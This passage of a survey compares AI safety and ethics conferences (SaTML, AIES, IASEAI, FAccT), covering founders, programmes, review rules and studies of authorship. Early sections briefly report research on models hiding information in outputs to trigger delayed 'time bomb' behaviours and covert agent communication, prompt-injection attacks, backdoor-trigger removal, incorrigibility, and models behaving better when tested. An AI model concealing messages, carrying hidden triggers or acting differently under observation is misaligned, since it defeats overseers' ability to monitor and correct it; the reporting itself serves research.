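For 2026, IEEE SaTML asked for papers on "the security, privacy, and fairness of learning algorithms and systems". Its listed topics do not include alignment, where researchers worry about what a model might do on its own, such as behaving well only while someone is watching. The closest topic is "secure and safe machine learning in practice".

Only one of the 21 papers comes close to these worries, and it is a borderline case. Ahmed Salem, Andrew Paverd and Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft questioned the usual assumption that a language model remembers nothing once a conversation ends. They showed that a model can hide information in its output and recover it when someone later gives it that output. They used this to build "time bombs", hidden behaviours that start only after a series of conversations has met certain conditions. So far this is an attack, since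 someone has to prompt or train the model to do it. They also considered whether AI agents could communicate secretly in this way, and whether models might one day start doing so without anyone's help, a possibility they called speculative but concerning.

A broader definition of safety gives a higher count, since six of the 21 papers, including this one, concern language models or the assistants that companies build on them. Yizhu Wang and colleagues worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. They trained a separate filter to delete the instructions before the agent reads them, and report that attacks then almost never succeeded on several standard tests. This work matters to anyone who lets an agent read their email, whatever they think about alignment.

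The competitions are also closer to alignment than the list of topics suggests. In one of the four described in IEEE SaTML's *Competitions*, participants received language models with hidden triggers and had to make them safe without seeing the training data. An alignment researcher who fears that a model has learned to conceal a bad goal faces a similar problem. The competitors had an easier task, though, because they knew that someone had planted a trigger, while the researcher can't be sure that the model has a hidden goal at all.

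Alignment researchers could therefore learn useful methods at SaTML, but judging by that first day, they would meet few people working on their own questions.

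## IASEAI and other conferences founded for AI safety and ethics

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) gave alignment researchers a venue five years before SaTML did. It first met in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018, about three weeks before the first FAT*, and its first paper session was on value alignment.

Two professional societies, the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded AIES. They wrote in their call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, that they had "joined forces to start a new conference". Unlike the FAT* organisers, who had named four workshops they were building on, the founders of AIES named none, although researchers had already discussed AI and ethics at workshops at AAAI's large general conference, which is also called AAAI.

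Being founded by two societies made some things easier for AIES. The societies could sign contracts and publish the papers, while the founders of FAT* had to run their first conference without a society. The societies behind AIES took more of a risk on whether people would attend, but registration sold out at over 300, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

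### What AAAI and the ACM wanted from AIES

The founders of AIES said they started it because of four concerns: value alignment, the handling of data and bias, regulation, and people losing their jobs to machines. They wanted philosophers, economists, lawyers, psychologists and historians to work on these with computer scientists. Their list of twelve topics included fairness and transparency, the whole of FAT*'s subject, as well as "human-level AI" and "controlling AI". A paper on whether a machine might resist being switched off would have fit AIES but had no obvious place in FAT*'s six tracks.

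Four programme chairs represented the main subjects. Jason Furman, an economist, was responsible for jobs, Gary Marchant for law, Huw Price for philosophy and Francesca Rossi of IBM for AI.

The founders also tried to suit the publishing habits of each discipline. Authors could choose to publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, with a link to the full paper, so a philosopher could speak in New Orleans and still send the paper to a philosophy journal. They could also present work already published elsewhere, as long as they chose the abstract option. FAT* had a similar option.

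### The first AIES programme

The table is based on the timetable in AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) and shows how the organisers divided the time. It leaves out posters, receptions and breaks.

| Part of the programme | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 8 | 32 papers in eight sessions |
| Invited talks | 5 | Self-driving cars, civil liberties, jobs, the limits of good values, empathy |
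| Panels | about 2 | Superhuman intelligence; technical standards |

Research papers took up a little over half of the time. Each session had four ten-minute talks, followed by a twenty-minute panel where all four authors answered questions. The talks were short, but the panel let people from other fields ask what a talk had meant.

Half of the 32 papers were in sessions on AI, a quarter in sessions on law and a quarter in sessions on philosophy. The topic of jobs had a programme chair and an invited talk but no session of papers. The economist Furman instead chaired the sessions on value alignment and on bias.

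Those two sessions had four papers each, so alignment and fairness got equal time. But "value alignment" covered more in 2018 than an alignment researcher might expect today. In one paper, Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers had a robot learn social norms for moving among people. Only Ryan Carey's paper, on "incorrigibility", was clearly about a system that might not accept correction from its makers. In the session on bias, Sarah Tan and three colleagues trained a transparent model to imitate one whose workings were hidden, so that they could look for bias in the hidden model. Their paper would have suited FAT* equally well.

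The law sessions included some of the work closest to today's debates about safety. Matthijs Maas asked what regulators could learn from the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex systems will sometimes fail even if nobody is careless. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the risks of talking about AI development as a race.

People from outside AI research gave four of the five invited talks. They were a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, a labour economist, a philosopher and a Buddhist monk who worked at MIT. In the fifth, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad presented the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose what a self-driving car should do when every option will hurt somebody. They had collected 40 million decisions from 3 million people in 200 countries and territories, and found groups of countries with clearly different preferences.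 They hoped such results would help people agree on principles for machines.

The philosopher Patrick Lin also talked about self-driving cars but was less hopeful. He argued that ethical problems arise even when a car is only deciding where in its lane to drive, because good values can conflict and there may be no right answer. Giving a machine good values might therefore help less than people expect.

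The AIES organisers also wanted to reach the public, so they opened the conference at Tulane University with a free panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", where anyone could ask questions. FAT* had put more effort into tutorials that taught lawyers some statistics and statisticians some law. Both conferences were interdisciplinary, but AIES was broader and gave people less help understanding each other's methods.

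### AIES beside AAAI, and later on its own

AAAI provided the logistics for the first AIES and held it just before its own conference, in the same city, to highlight the overlap between the two. General AI researchers could attend both on one trip, which is the main advantage of a workshop, but the AIES organisers chose their own reviewers and published their own proceedings. They also gave 20 of the 65 student applicants free registration and a travel grant.

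AIES no longer meets alongside AAAI. The ninth edition, in Malmö, Sweden, had its own dates, 12–14 October 2026. According to AAAI (2026), the organisers now choose chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The social sciences have replaced jobs, which was one of the areas in 2018.

The four keynotes in Malmö also suggest a change. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists Sandra Wachter on threats to human rights protection, Stefan Larsson on AI in Nordic public services, Irina Shklovski on the limits of responsible AI, and Tadayoshi Kohno on what AI ethics could learn from 25 years of computer security. None of the talk titles mentions superhuman AI or loss of control, the subject AIES opened with in 2018. Four titles are thin evidence, and the papers may well be more varied, but a safety researcher reading this list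 would probably not feel that the conference was mainly for her.

### Why Stuart Russell and others founded IASEAI

Several people from the first AIES later helped start the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was on the AIES programme committee and is now the association's president. Bart Selman was on the same committee, and Rossi was a programme chair. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists both Selman and Rossi on IASEAI's steering committee, though the list may be out of date.

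The idea for IASEAI came out of governments' efforts to cooperate on AI safety. In November 2023, the British government invited other governments and AI companies to a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, these efforts then lost momentum, and in May 2024 a steering committee under Russell began work on "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". The founders registered the association as a nonprofit that November and held its first conference less than three months later.

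IASEAI's founders created the association and its conference at almost the same time, whereas AAAI and the ACM were old societies that already ran many conferences and added another. The founders wanted to influence governments from the beginning. They aim to develop the technical basis for "provably safe" AI and to get rules that governments can enforce, so that companies are not left to regulate themselves.

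The steering committee reflects both aims. The doc.surf list includes AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Eric Horvitz, and the heads of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the RAND Corporation, two research institutes that advise on policy. It also includes Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry, and Max Tegmark, who has campaigned to slow AI development because of its risks to humanity.

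The association seems to take the word "ethical" in its name seriously. Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, who are known for their work on bias and on AI's environmental impact, sit on its Community Committee with Rossi. Helen McElhinney, who runs the CDAC Network, chairs a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is shaping decisions about them, which would be a normal subject at FAccT.

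IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network. FAccT and SaTML are conferences with authors, reviewers and attendees, but they have no comparable membership between meetings. IASEAI's members can work on policy all year, so the conference is only one part of what the association does.

### The first conference, at the OECD

IASEAI held its first conference in Paris on 6–7 February 2025, at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Politicians and company executives were coming to Paris for the AI Action Summit a few days later, so the timing was convenient for researchers who wanted to talk to governments.

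Admission was free but by invitation only. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* says that applicants had to submit either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. A civil servant or journalist could therefore attend without research to present. Selecting attendees helps to fill a small building with a good mix of professions. It also lets the organisers decide who hears the discussion, whereas anyone who pays can normally attend a research conference. The association could afford free admission partly because it had donors, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

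Russell opened the meeting by warning that humanity could have a future with safe and ethical AI or one with no AI, but that "we are currently pursuing a third option" (quoted in Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*). Russell compared the situation to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that has to stay in the air forever, without any safety standards.

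The conference had more than 40 talks, with separate tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a keynote by video on what it means for an AI system to understand something. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, wanted legal systems to prepare for AI before problems arose.

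Some of the talks were technical. Evi Micha applied voting theory to alignment. Companies often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. People disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine their judgements into one score. Voting theorists have studied similar problems for centuries, and Micha asked what developers could learn from them. Aida Brankovic, from an Australian health research centre, presented guidelines for AI systems that help doctors make decisions.

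The number of attendees is unclear. The CDAC Network says the conference "drew thousands of participants", which seems too many for an invitation-only meeting at the OECD, unless the number includes online viewers. The association streamed the talks, and ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, recommended the recordings to its readers.

At the end, IASEAI published a ten-point call to action asking for international cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. *IASEAI '25* (2025), a report by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that sent a representative, describes many speakers as worried that AI was advancing faster than the government rules meant to deal with its risks. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who had also attended, complained a few days later that the official summit had pushed safety aside in favour of business. The governments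 in Paris seem to have taken little notice of the researchers who had met there the week before.

### The second conference, at UNESCO

The second conference was longer, running from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that "more than 800 researchers from 65 countries" attended, though they were probably not all researchers. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (Werner, 2026), for example, announced that BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, would send someone to a full-day workshop on governance.

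If the figure is roughly right, IASEAI's second conference was much larger than the first AIES and nearly twice the size of the first FAT*. But FAT* had a waiting list of several hundred people, and its organisers had less help from famous people.

The 2026 conference also had workshops. The organisers of one, on manipulation and the reliability of information, invited anyone to apply to present a poster or a five-minute lightning talk. On their form, from AIMII, they set a deadline of 10 January and promised decisions by 17 January, much sooner than a main-track author would expect. A group with a new subject could thus start with a workshop at IASEAI, as the fairness researchers had at NeurIPS.

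Other sessions dealt more with policy. In one, Nathan Walker of Rutgers University presented an index of AI and human rights and discussed it with a panel, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab.

### A research conference or a policy meeting?

The first IASEAI conference was mainly a policy meeting, though it included a good deal of research. The organisers chose the date and place to be near governments, admitted people without a paper, and ended the conference with demands to lawmakers. The AIES founders had also invited lawyers and economists, but their call required every paper to take "a scientific approach" and state its contribution to research.

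The speakers were more academic than this suggests. Of ten prominent participants in 2025, six do AI research: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Mitchell, Tegmark and Anca Dragan, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind. The other four were Crawford, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology. However, these ten are a poor sample of the speakers at more than 40 talks, and the less famous ones may have been more or less technical.

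By 2026, IASEAI had become more like an academic conference. It had workshops with open calls, and AAAI processed its accepted papers for formal proceedings. Doctoral students who went to Paris could now publish a paper as well as meet regulators. IASEAI is therefore both a research conference and a policy meeting, which seems to be what its organisers want.

Combining a research conference with policy advocacy can discourage researchers who disagree with the advocacy from taking part. A researcher who doubts that current AI systems pose any serious danger, and has an experiment to support her view, could submit it to IASEAI. But she would be presenting it at the conference of an association that campaigns for binding safety rules, and she might prefer to go elsewhere even if she expected a fair review. If enough researchers like her stay away, the remaining speakers will hear fewer good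 objections to their work. IASEAI could reduce this problem by keeping its reviewers independent of its policy staff. It already treats research, policy, education and community as separate areas of its work.

### A separate conference or a track at a general one

AAAI, meanwhile, included a special track on AI alignment in its 2026 conference, with the usual submission procedure but slightly different review criteria. It asked reviewers to consider whether a paper dealt with a problem central to making AI systems safe, secure and aligned with human values, and whether its authors knew the existing work on alignment.

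One of the best reasons to start a separate safety conference is to have reviewers who understand the subject, but an alignment track at a general conference weakens that reason. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model behaves better when it can detect that someone is testing it. A reviewer from another field might ask why she did not improve the model's score on a standard benchmark. Reviewers in the alignment track should see why the finding matters, and she would still be at a conference full of people who build AI systems.

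Authors had to choose between the alignment track and the main track when they submitted. AAAI would not move papers from one to the other, even if reviewers thought a paper was good but not really about alignment. Researchers also depend on AAAI to offer the track again, much as workshop organisers depend on their host.

A separate conference is more useful if a researcher wants to reach people who would never attend AAAI. A regulator at IASEAI might learn that companies' safety tests are less reliable than they look, and ask for tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use. Sending the regulator a two-page summary would be cheaper than organising a conference, but the regulator can't put questions to a summary. A regulator who has met the researcher is also more likely to ring her when a company claims that its model has passed.

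The best reason for safety researchers to stay at the general conferences is that the people who can fix the problem are mostly the engineers who train models. If safety researchers present their results mainly to each other and to officials, engineers may come to think of safety as another department's job. But engineers can also easily miss the alignment track at a conference with thousands of papers, so sharing a venue helps only if they have a reason to attend that track.

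## How a separate conference changes its topics and members

Suppose a sociologist interviews staff at a child-protection hotline and finds that they often ignore the program that scores each call for risk. Her paper has no new algorithm or benchmark result, so a reviewer at ICML could fairly reject it as a poor fit, even if the interviews were excellent.

FAccT's organisers can write a call that covers interview studies and choose reviewers who know how to assess them. The conference invites work from law, the social sciences, the humanities and policy, as well as computer science and statistics, according to ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*. In 2025, it also asked reviewers how far a paper "holistically considers the sociotechnical nature of the studied systems", which means looking at the people and institutions around a program as well as its code. A paper that proved a theorem about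 a classifier without mentioning who would use it could lose marks at FAccT, though it might do well at ICML.

The papers that reviewers accept one year affect who submits the next. Other sociologists read the hotline paper, realise they could publish at FAccT too, and submit their own work. Some of them later become reviewers. But an engineer who gets two puzzled reviews from sociologists may send her next paper to ICML, leaving FAccT with one fewer engineer to review engineering papers.

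The choice of reviewers probably matters at least as much as the wording of the call for papers, because people with different training notice different things. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, participants from human-computer interaction brought up bias in models more often than participants from AI, who judged their systems only by standard measures such as precision.

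### What FAccT published in its first four years

The most detailed evidence comes from Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*. They read the 224 papers from the meetings of 2018 to 2021, of which 186 were full-length and the rest extended abstracts, and labelled each by topic, method and discipline.

Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability of 26% each, and long-term impact of 17% (a paper could have several topics). The team classed 61.3% of the papers as STEM and 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts, with 9.9% in law and 11.3% in philosophy. Law and the social sciences therefore had a significant share of the programme, but most papers were still technical.

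These papers had also interpreted the words in the conference's name rather narrowly. Most papers on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation.

Laufer and colleagues tracked how the topics changed using a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that often appear together and treats each paper as a mixture of those sets. They found 22 topics and set one aside because it consisted of words like "may" and "possibly". Machine learning and four fairness topics dominated every year, but law, social science and ethics grew over the period, and accountability grew each year.

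The size of this growth is hard to judge from the yearly results, because the team measured each topic relative to its own average and spread over only four meetings. A topic that rose from 2% to 3% of the text could appear to grow as much as one that rose from 2% to 20%. But by 2021, law, social science and ethics had become one of the most common themes overall, so the growth was probably substantial.

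The team also mapped the citations between FAccT papers and the papers that cited them or that they cited. An algorithm divided this map into groups by looking for the highest value of

Q = (1/m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − (kᵢⁱⁿ · kⱼᵒᵘᵗ)/m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the total number of citations, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if paper j cites paper i and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the number of citations from j to i expected by chance, given how many papers cite i and how many j cites. The last term is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is therefore high when papers cite their own group far more than chance would predict.

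Fairness and machine learning formed a single group. Moritz Hardt, a co-founder of FAT/ML, and two colleagues published its most-cited paper at NeurIPS in 2016. The most-cited paper in the group on social science, ethics and accountability appeared at FAT* in 2019. One paper per group is weak evidence, but it suggests that technical researchers were still building on work from their old conference, NeurIPS, while social scientists had started to build on work from FAT*.

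### What the members thought

Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Of these, 44 had a background in STEM and 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, including some who reported both. At least 15 had both written and reviewed papers for FAccT. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

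Respondents rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 on average for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how having reviewers from different disciplines affected the quality of peer review. Allowing for chance, the averages probably lie between 3.6 and 4.3 for exposure and between 2.7 and 3.6 for reviewing. Members thus felt they had learned from other fields, but were unsure whether reviewers from those fields judged their papers well. Engineers and social scientists seem to have agreed, since the scores did not vary noticeably with respondents' backgrounds.

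The team also asked members to rate five types of research. Respondents rated new algorithms highly for intellectual merit but lower for effect on the world and future priority.

In their written comments, respondents described a conference split between engineers, social scientists and activists. One had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers" several times, and found this shocking at a conference about fairness. Another objected to people judging research by ideology instead of science. Critics of technology also complained, among other things, that authors kept making small improvements to systems without asking whether anyone should use them. One respondent thought the real division was between "those who see incremental progress as progress" and those who wanted a revolution.

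Several respondents wanted FAccT to sort papers and reviewers by expertise, much as the organisers of the 2020 meeting had done. Another warned that this would create silos in which researchers reviewed only papers from their own discipline. Respondents also complained about industry's influence, and one blamed an echo chamber for the conference's failure to deal with the problems of people affected by algorithms.

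One respondent feared that FAccT might isolate "people who are concerned with values-oriented work" from the main technical community, a concern that bears directly on the decision to leave the mainstream ML conferences.

The survey can't show whether this isolation has happened, because the team wrote only to people who had taken part in FAccT. The people most likely to notice it are NeurIPS regulars who used to argue with fairness researchers at poster sessions and no longer meet any.

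The 6.5% response rate is a more general problem, because people with a grievance or a strong loyalty may have been more likely to answer, and the ranges above don't account for that. The average score for exposure to other disciplines would be about 1.2 if the 860 people who gave no score had all given a 1, and about 4.9 if they had all given a 5. Neither is plausible, but the true average could easily be half a point away from 3.95. The written complaints are less affected, since a single credible account of disdain for engineers is enough to show that it happened, though not how often.

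A 2025 poll gives a friendlier picture. At that year's meeting in Athens, six people helped Dudy, Simson and Long write 33 statements about what the conference was and should be (*Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). The researchers posted these on Polis, a website where people can agree, disagree or pass on statements and add their own, but cannot reply to each other directly. By the start of August, 128 people had voted, and there were 59 usable statements.

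Most voters agreed that FAccT was doing well at respectful exchange between disciplines, and most wanted more cross-disciplinary meetings beyond the social events. Voters recognised that the conference leaned towards the United States and the West. Local meetups for people whose visa problems kept them from travelling had 71% support, and nobody opposed them. Voters were divided on industry and on what practical use the conference should be.

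These voters were also self-selected, and Dudy and colleagues put them at about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's Slack channel, the same rate as in the earlier survey. Early statements got more votes than later ones because only nine people came back to vote again. Even if the majority is real, it may mean either that engineers and critics are getting on better than in 2021 or that the engineers who felt unwelcome have left.

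### Who takes part

Publication records avoid the problem of low response rates. In *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, Acuna and Liang (2021) compared FAccT and AIES with ten large computing conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, from 2018 to 2020. They assigned each author the field in which they had published most over the previous ten years, and used a computer model to guess gender and race from names.

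| | FAccT and AIES | Ten large computing conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 381 | 14,179 |
| Diversity of fields (entropy) | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| Authorships from the United States | 74% | 42% |
| Authorships from China | 8 in total | 19% |
| Male authors (estimated) | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| White authors (estimated) | 52% | 37.2% |
| Black authors (estimated) | 3.4% | 2.7% |

Entropy here is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of authors from field i. It is zero if all authors come from one field, and rises as they spread more evenly over more fields. FAccT and AIES were clearly more varied by this measure, although computer science and AI still accounted for 70% of the total, compared with 88% at the other conferences.

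They were less varied by country. The near absence of Chinese authors probably also explains much of the difference in the share of white authors, since 48.6% of authors at the ten conferences were Asian by the same estimate. The difference in Black authorship was not statistically significant. Names are also poor evidence of race, because many Black and white Americans share surnames.

In *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (2023), Tafesse, Young and colleagues examined the experiences of people who had attended three AI ethics conferences. After a year's work, Tafesse concluded that Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour had done much to set the field's research agenda but were still underrepresented at its conferences.

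Acuna and Liang also found that about 25% of FAccT and AIES authors had published at the ten computing conferences, while only 0.92% of authors at the computing conferences had published at FAccT or AIES. They took this as a sign that the new conferences were not drawing people away. But the 0.92% is weak evidence, because the 381 FAccT and AIES papers could only have involved a small share of the people who wrote the other 14,179. Finding out whether fairness researchers had left NeurIPS would require following the same people for several years before and after 2018.

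### Whose data they use

The people studied in FAccT papers are also mostly Western. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from psychology's acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It examined 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022, of which 128 used data on people from identifiable countries. In 84% of these 128 papers, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. The equivalent figure for Western countries at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, was 76%.

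They also divided each country's share of the papers by its share of the world's population, so a score of 1 would mean proportional attention. The United States scored 10.85 and India 0.20. Small countries can have strange results on this measure, and Iceland scored 93.79 because of one paper.

Much of the bias comes from the datasets that authors reuse. About 70% of the 128 papers relied entirely on ready-made data. Adult, which contains incomes from an American national survey, appeared in 23 papers. COMPAS, which covers Americans' risk of reoffending, appeared in 21, and German Credit in 13. Laufer and colleagues found the same three at the top of their list. Adult dates from 1996 and German Credit from 1994, so machine learning researchers were continuing an old habit when they used them at the new conference.

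Septiandri and colleagues say in their abstract that only researchers who gathered their own local data made the conference less American. Their tests don't quite support this, because they found no statistically significant difference in Western bias between ready-made data and data that researchers collected themselves. Only 35 papers relied entirely on researchers' own data, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. They also compared FAccT with CHI rather than with NeurIPS or ICML, so their figures can't show whether fairness researchers would have studied a wider range of people if they had stayed at machine learning conferences.

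### The argument of *CounterFAccTual*

*CounterFAccTual* (Gansky and McDonald, 2022) argues that FAccT researchers were working on the wrong stage of the problem. It holds that whether a program treats people fairly depends mainly on what happens after it leaves the lab, including who uses it, who checks it and what the people it harms can do. The paper compares this to face masks. A manufacturer can show that a mask works under test conditions, but can't decide how carefully a hospital should check its suppliers during a pandemic.

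Their main example was documentation. Researchers have proposed that every dataset or model should come with a record of where it came from and what it is suitable for. According to Gansky and McDonald, supporters expect developers to think harder about ethics while writing the record, buyers to choose better products, and people harmed by a program to use the record in court.

They doubted all of this. Developers can change only what their employers' business allows. Data brokers merge datasets from many sources and have commercial reasons to keep those sources secret, so the record of where the data came from is often gone by the time a bank buys it. Someone who loses a loan because of a faulty score still needs a lawyer. A 2017 study found that low-income Americans got inadequate or no legal help with 86% of the civil legal problems they reported.

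They wanted researchers to work on ways for people to challenge decisions and take part in governing these programs, and on links with courts and other institutions. Their model was the ethics board that oversees medical experiments. They argued that the board protects patients through its continuing authority over the researchers, and that a form without such a board does not protect them.

Laufer and colleagues' findings support part of this, since most work on accountability at FAccT did concern how companies could govern themselves. But Gansky and McDonald based their case on about ten publications that they considered representative of critical work at FAccT, and several of these had appeared elsewhere, including one in *Communications of the ACM* and another in a journal of computational linguistics. The preoccupation with design was therefore not unique to FAccT.

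A defender of documentation could also reply that a court or regulator needs to know what went into a program before it can decide whether anyone was at fault. Gansky and McDonald agree that such records are necessary but say they are not enough. The disagreement is about whether work on documentation takes time and attention away from work on enforcement. Gansky and McDonald believe it does, but they did not measure it.

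FAccT's reviewers accepted the essay for the 2022 meeting, where Laufer's team also presented its study. That year the conference also published Young, Katell and Krafft's *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. ICML probably would not have accepted three papers criticizing fairness research. A conference with its own proceedings also gives critics a convenient body of work to examine. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), for example, surveyed the field through papers from FAccT and AIES.

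### What might have changed anyway

Fairness research would surely have grown without a conference of its own, because computer scientists were becoming more interested in ethics whether or not they went to FAccT. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) found that words related to ethics were rare in the titles of papers at AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and another large AI conference. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the number of such titles at AI conferences more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, though the average stayed low. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) counts several dozen workshops on fairness and ethics at major computer science conferences, and mentions a list of more than 300 university courses.

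The falling share of male authors probably had little to do with separation either. Between 2018 and 2020, the share fell by 12 percentage points at FAccT and AIES and by 9 at the ten computing conferences, and Acuna and Liang found no significant difference between the two declines.

A separate conference more plausibly changes the mix of disciplines. Acuna and Liang compared the change in the diversity of fields at FAccT and AIES with the change at the other conferences over the same years, to cancel out any trend common to all of computing. Diversity grew significantly more at FAccT and AIES. Three years is a short period, but the result fits the organisers' decision, by 2020, to give social scientists and lawyers their own committees. The organisers of a NeurIPS workshop could not have done this for the main track.

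A separate conference does not automatically attract a wide range of people. FAccT became more varied because its organisers used their independence to invite lawyers and social scientists. SaTML's founders also wrote their own call for papers and chose their own reviewers, but most of its authors are still computer scientists.

The American bias is harder to explain. Researchers brought American datasets with them from machine learning, but that can't explain all of the bias, because the share of American authors was much higher at FAccT and AIES than at the general conferences. The move towards law and policy may have made it worse, since a paper on American discrimination law mostly interests Americans, while a proof about classifiers is equally useful in any country. One respondent to the survey by Laufer and colleagues complained that discussions at FAccT often assumed familiarity with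 values and ways of arguing that were prominent in the United States but much less so elsewhere.

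## Peer review and publication at a dedicated conference

Organisers who invite lawyers and sociologists to a conference also have to judge their papers fairly and publish them in a form that suits their careers. ICML's organisers seldom have to think about the form, because computer scientists expect to publish in conference proceedings. Since 2018, FAccT's organisers have given authors the option of publishing only an abstract. SaTML's organisers borrowed one of their paper categories from computer security, and IASEAI's organisers use an outside publisher, AAAI Press.

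In the table, FAccT's rules come from its call for 2027 and SaTML's from IEEE SaTML's call for 2025, except for the length of SaTML's discussion, which is from 2026. The last column relies on AAAI's instructions to authors whose papers IASEAI had already accepted for 2026, so it has dashes for the earlier stages.

| | FAccT | SaTML | IASEAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of paper | One kind, in six focus areas | Research, systematization of knowledge, position | — |
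| Maximum length without references | 14 pages, one column | 12 pages, two columns | 10 pages in the final version |
| Reviewers per paper | Usually three, plus an area chair | Two at first, more if the paper survives | — |
| Time for changes | 37 days, if the area chair asks for a revision | 14 days of discussion; a few papers get a major revision | — |
| Publisher | ACM (full paper or abstract) | IEEE | AAAI Press |
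| Preprint online | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with extra appendices |

### From submission to decision at FAccT

Authors register a title and abstract and choose one or more focus areas, such as "law and policy" or "system development and deployment". Reviewers and area chairs then bid for the papers they want to review. According to ACM FAccT, the programme chairs in 2026 combined these bids with the focus areas and each reviewer's publications. The sociologist who interviewed hotline staff would probably choose "experiences and interactions" and should get at least one reviewer who has also done interviews.

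The reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. They discuss it among themselves, and the area chair recommends a decision and explains it in a meta-review. Area chairs do not simply average the scores, and in 2026 some authors were confused when their papers were rejected despite positive scores. For 2027, ACM FAccT tells authors that the programme chairs will read every meta-review before the first decisions, to keep standards consistent.

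Two-thirds of the papers accepted for the 2026 conference in Montreal had gone through the new revision stage. Of 985 submissions, the chairs rejected 52 without review for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity. In the first round, area chairs accepted 109 papers, asked for revisions to 304 and rejected about 520. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, and 216 of the 304 papers (71%) were then accepted. Revision is therefore a likely reason for the higher acceptance rate that year.

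Some authors made every change the area chair had asked for and still had their papers rejected. ACM FAccT explained that making the changes was necessary but not sufficient for acceptance, partly because revision sometimes made a paper worse. New material could make the argument less coherent or draw attention to an existing problem.

The organisers have also lengthened the review process. In 2026 it took 13 weeks from submission to final decision, and reviewers had little more than a week to reread the revised papers. The chairs admitted that some reviews had too little detail to be useful. For 2027 the process takes 20 weeks, with almost eight between the revision deadline and the final decision. The organisers found the extra time by moving the submission deadline from January to November, which affects where else authors can send their papers.

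### Publishing only an abstract

Legal scholars publish mainly in law reviews, while sociologists and philosophers use journals and books. Suppose a law professor writes a paper on whether a rejected job applicant can sue the maker of a screening program. If the ACM published the full paper in June, a law review would probably consider it already published and refuse it. She would have to choose between speaking at FAccT and publishing where other lawyers would look.

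To avoid this problem, FAT* introduced the non-archival option in its first call for papers. FAccT's *Non-Archival Papers* explains that only the title, authors' names and abstract of such a paper appear in the proceedings and on the website. The professor can present her argument in Montreal, hear objections from computer scientists and then write the article. FAccT also accepts papers already under review at a law review or journal, as long as the journal hasn't accepted them by FAccT's deadline.

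Non-archival papers have to meet the same standard and page limit as archival ones, and reviewers are not told which option an author has chosen. Lawyers may keep their own citation style. But authors have to choose when they register the abstract and can't switch later, even if they hoped to publish in a law review and none accepted the paper.

Three reviewers and an area chair do the same work on a non-archival paper as on any other, but the proceedings contain only one paragraph about it. The full article may come out a year later in a journal that few computer scientists read, and other researchers will cite the journal. FAccT says that most authors have chosen archival publication, so the proceedings probably lose only a modest amount of text overall. However, the missing papers are presumably mainly in law, the humanities and the social sciences, the subjects FAccT worked hardest to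 attract. Anyone who later studies the conference through its full papers will find fewer legal arguments than the audience heard.

FAccT's non-archival option is for authors in fields that publish in journals. Nobody may use it for a paper that they plan to send to another archival conference, such as ICLR.

### Three kinds of paper at SaTML

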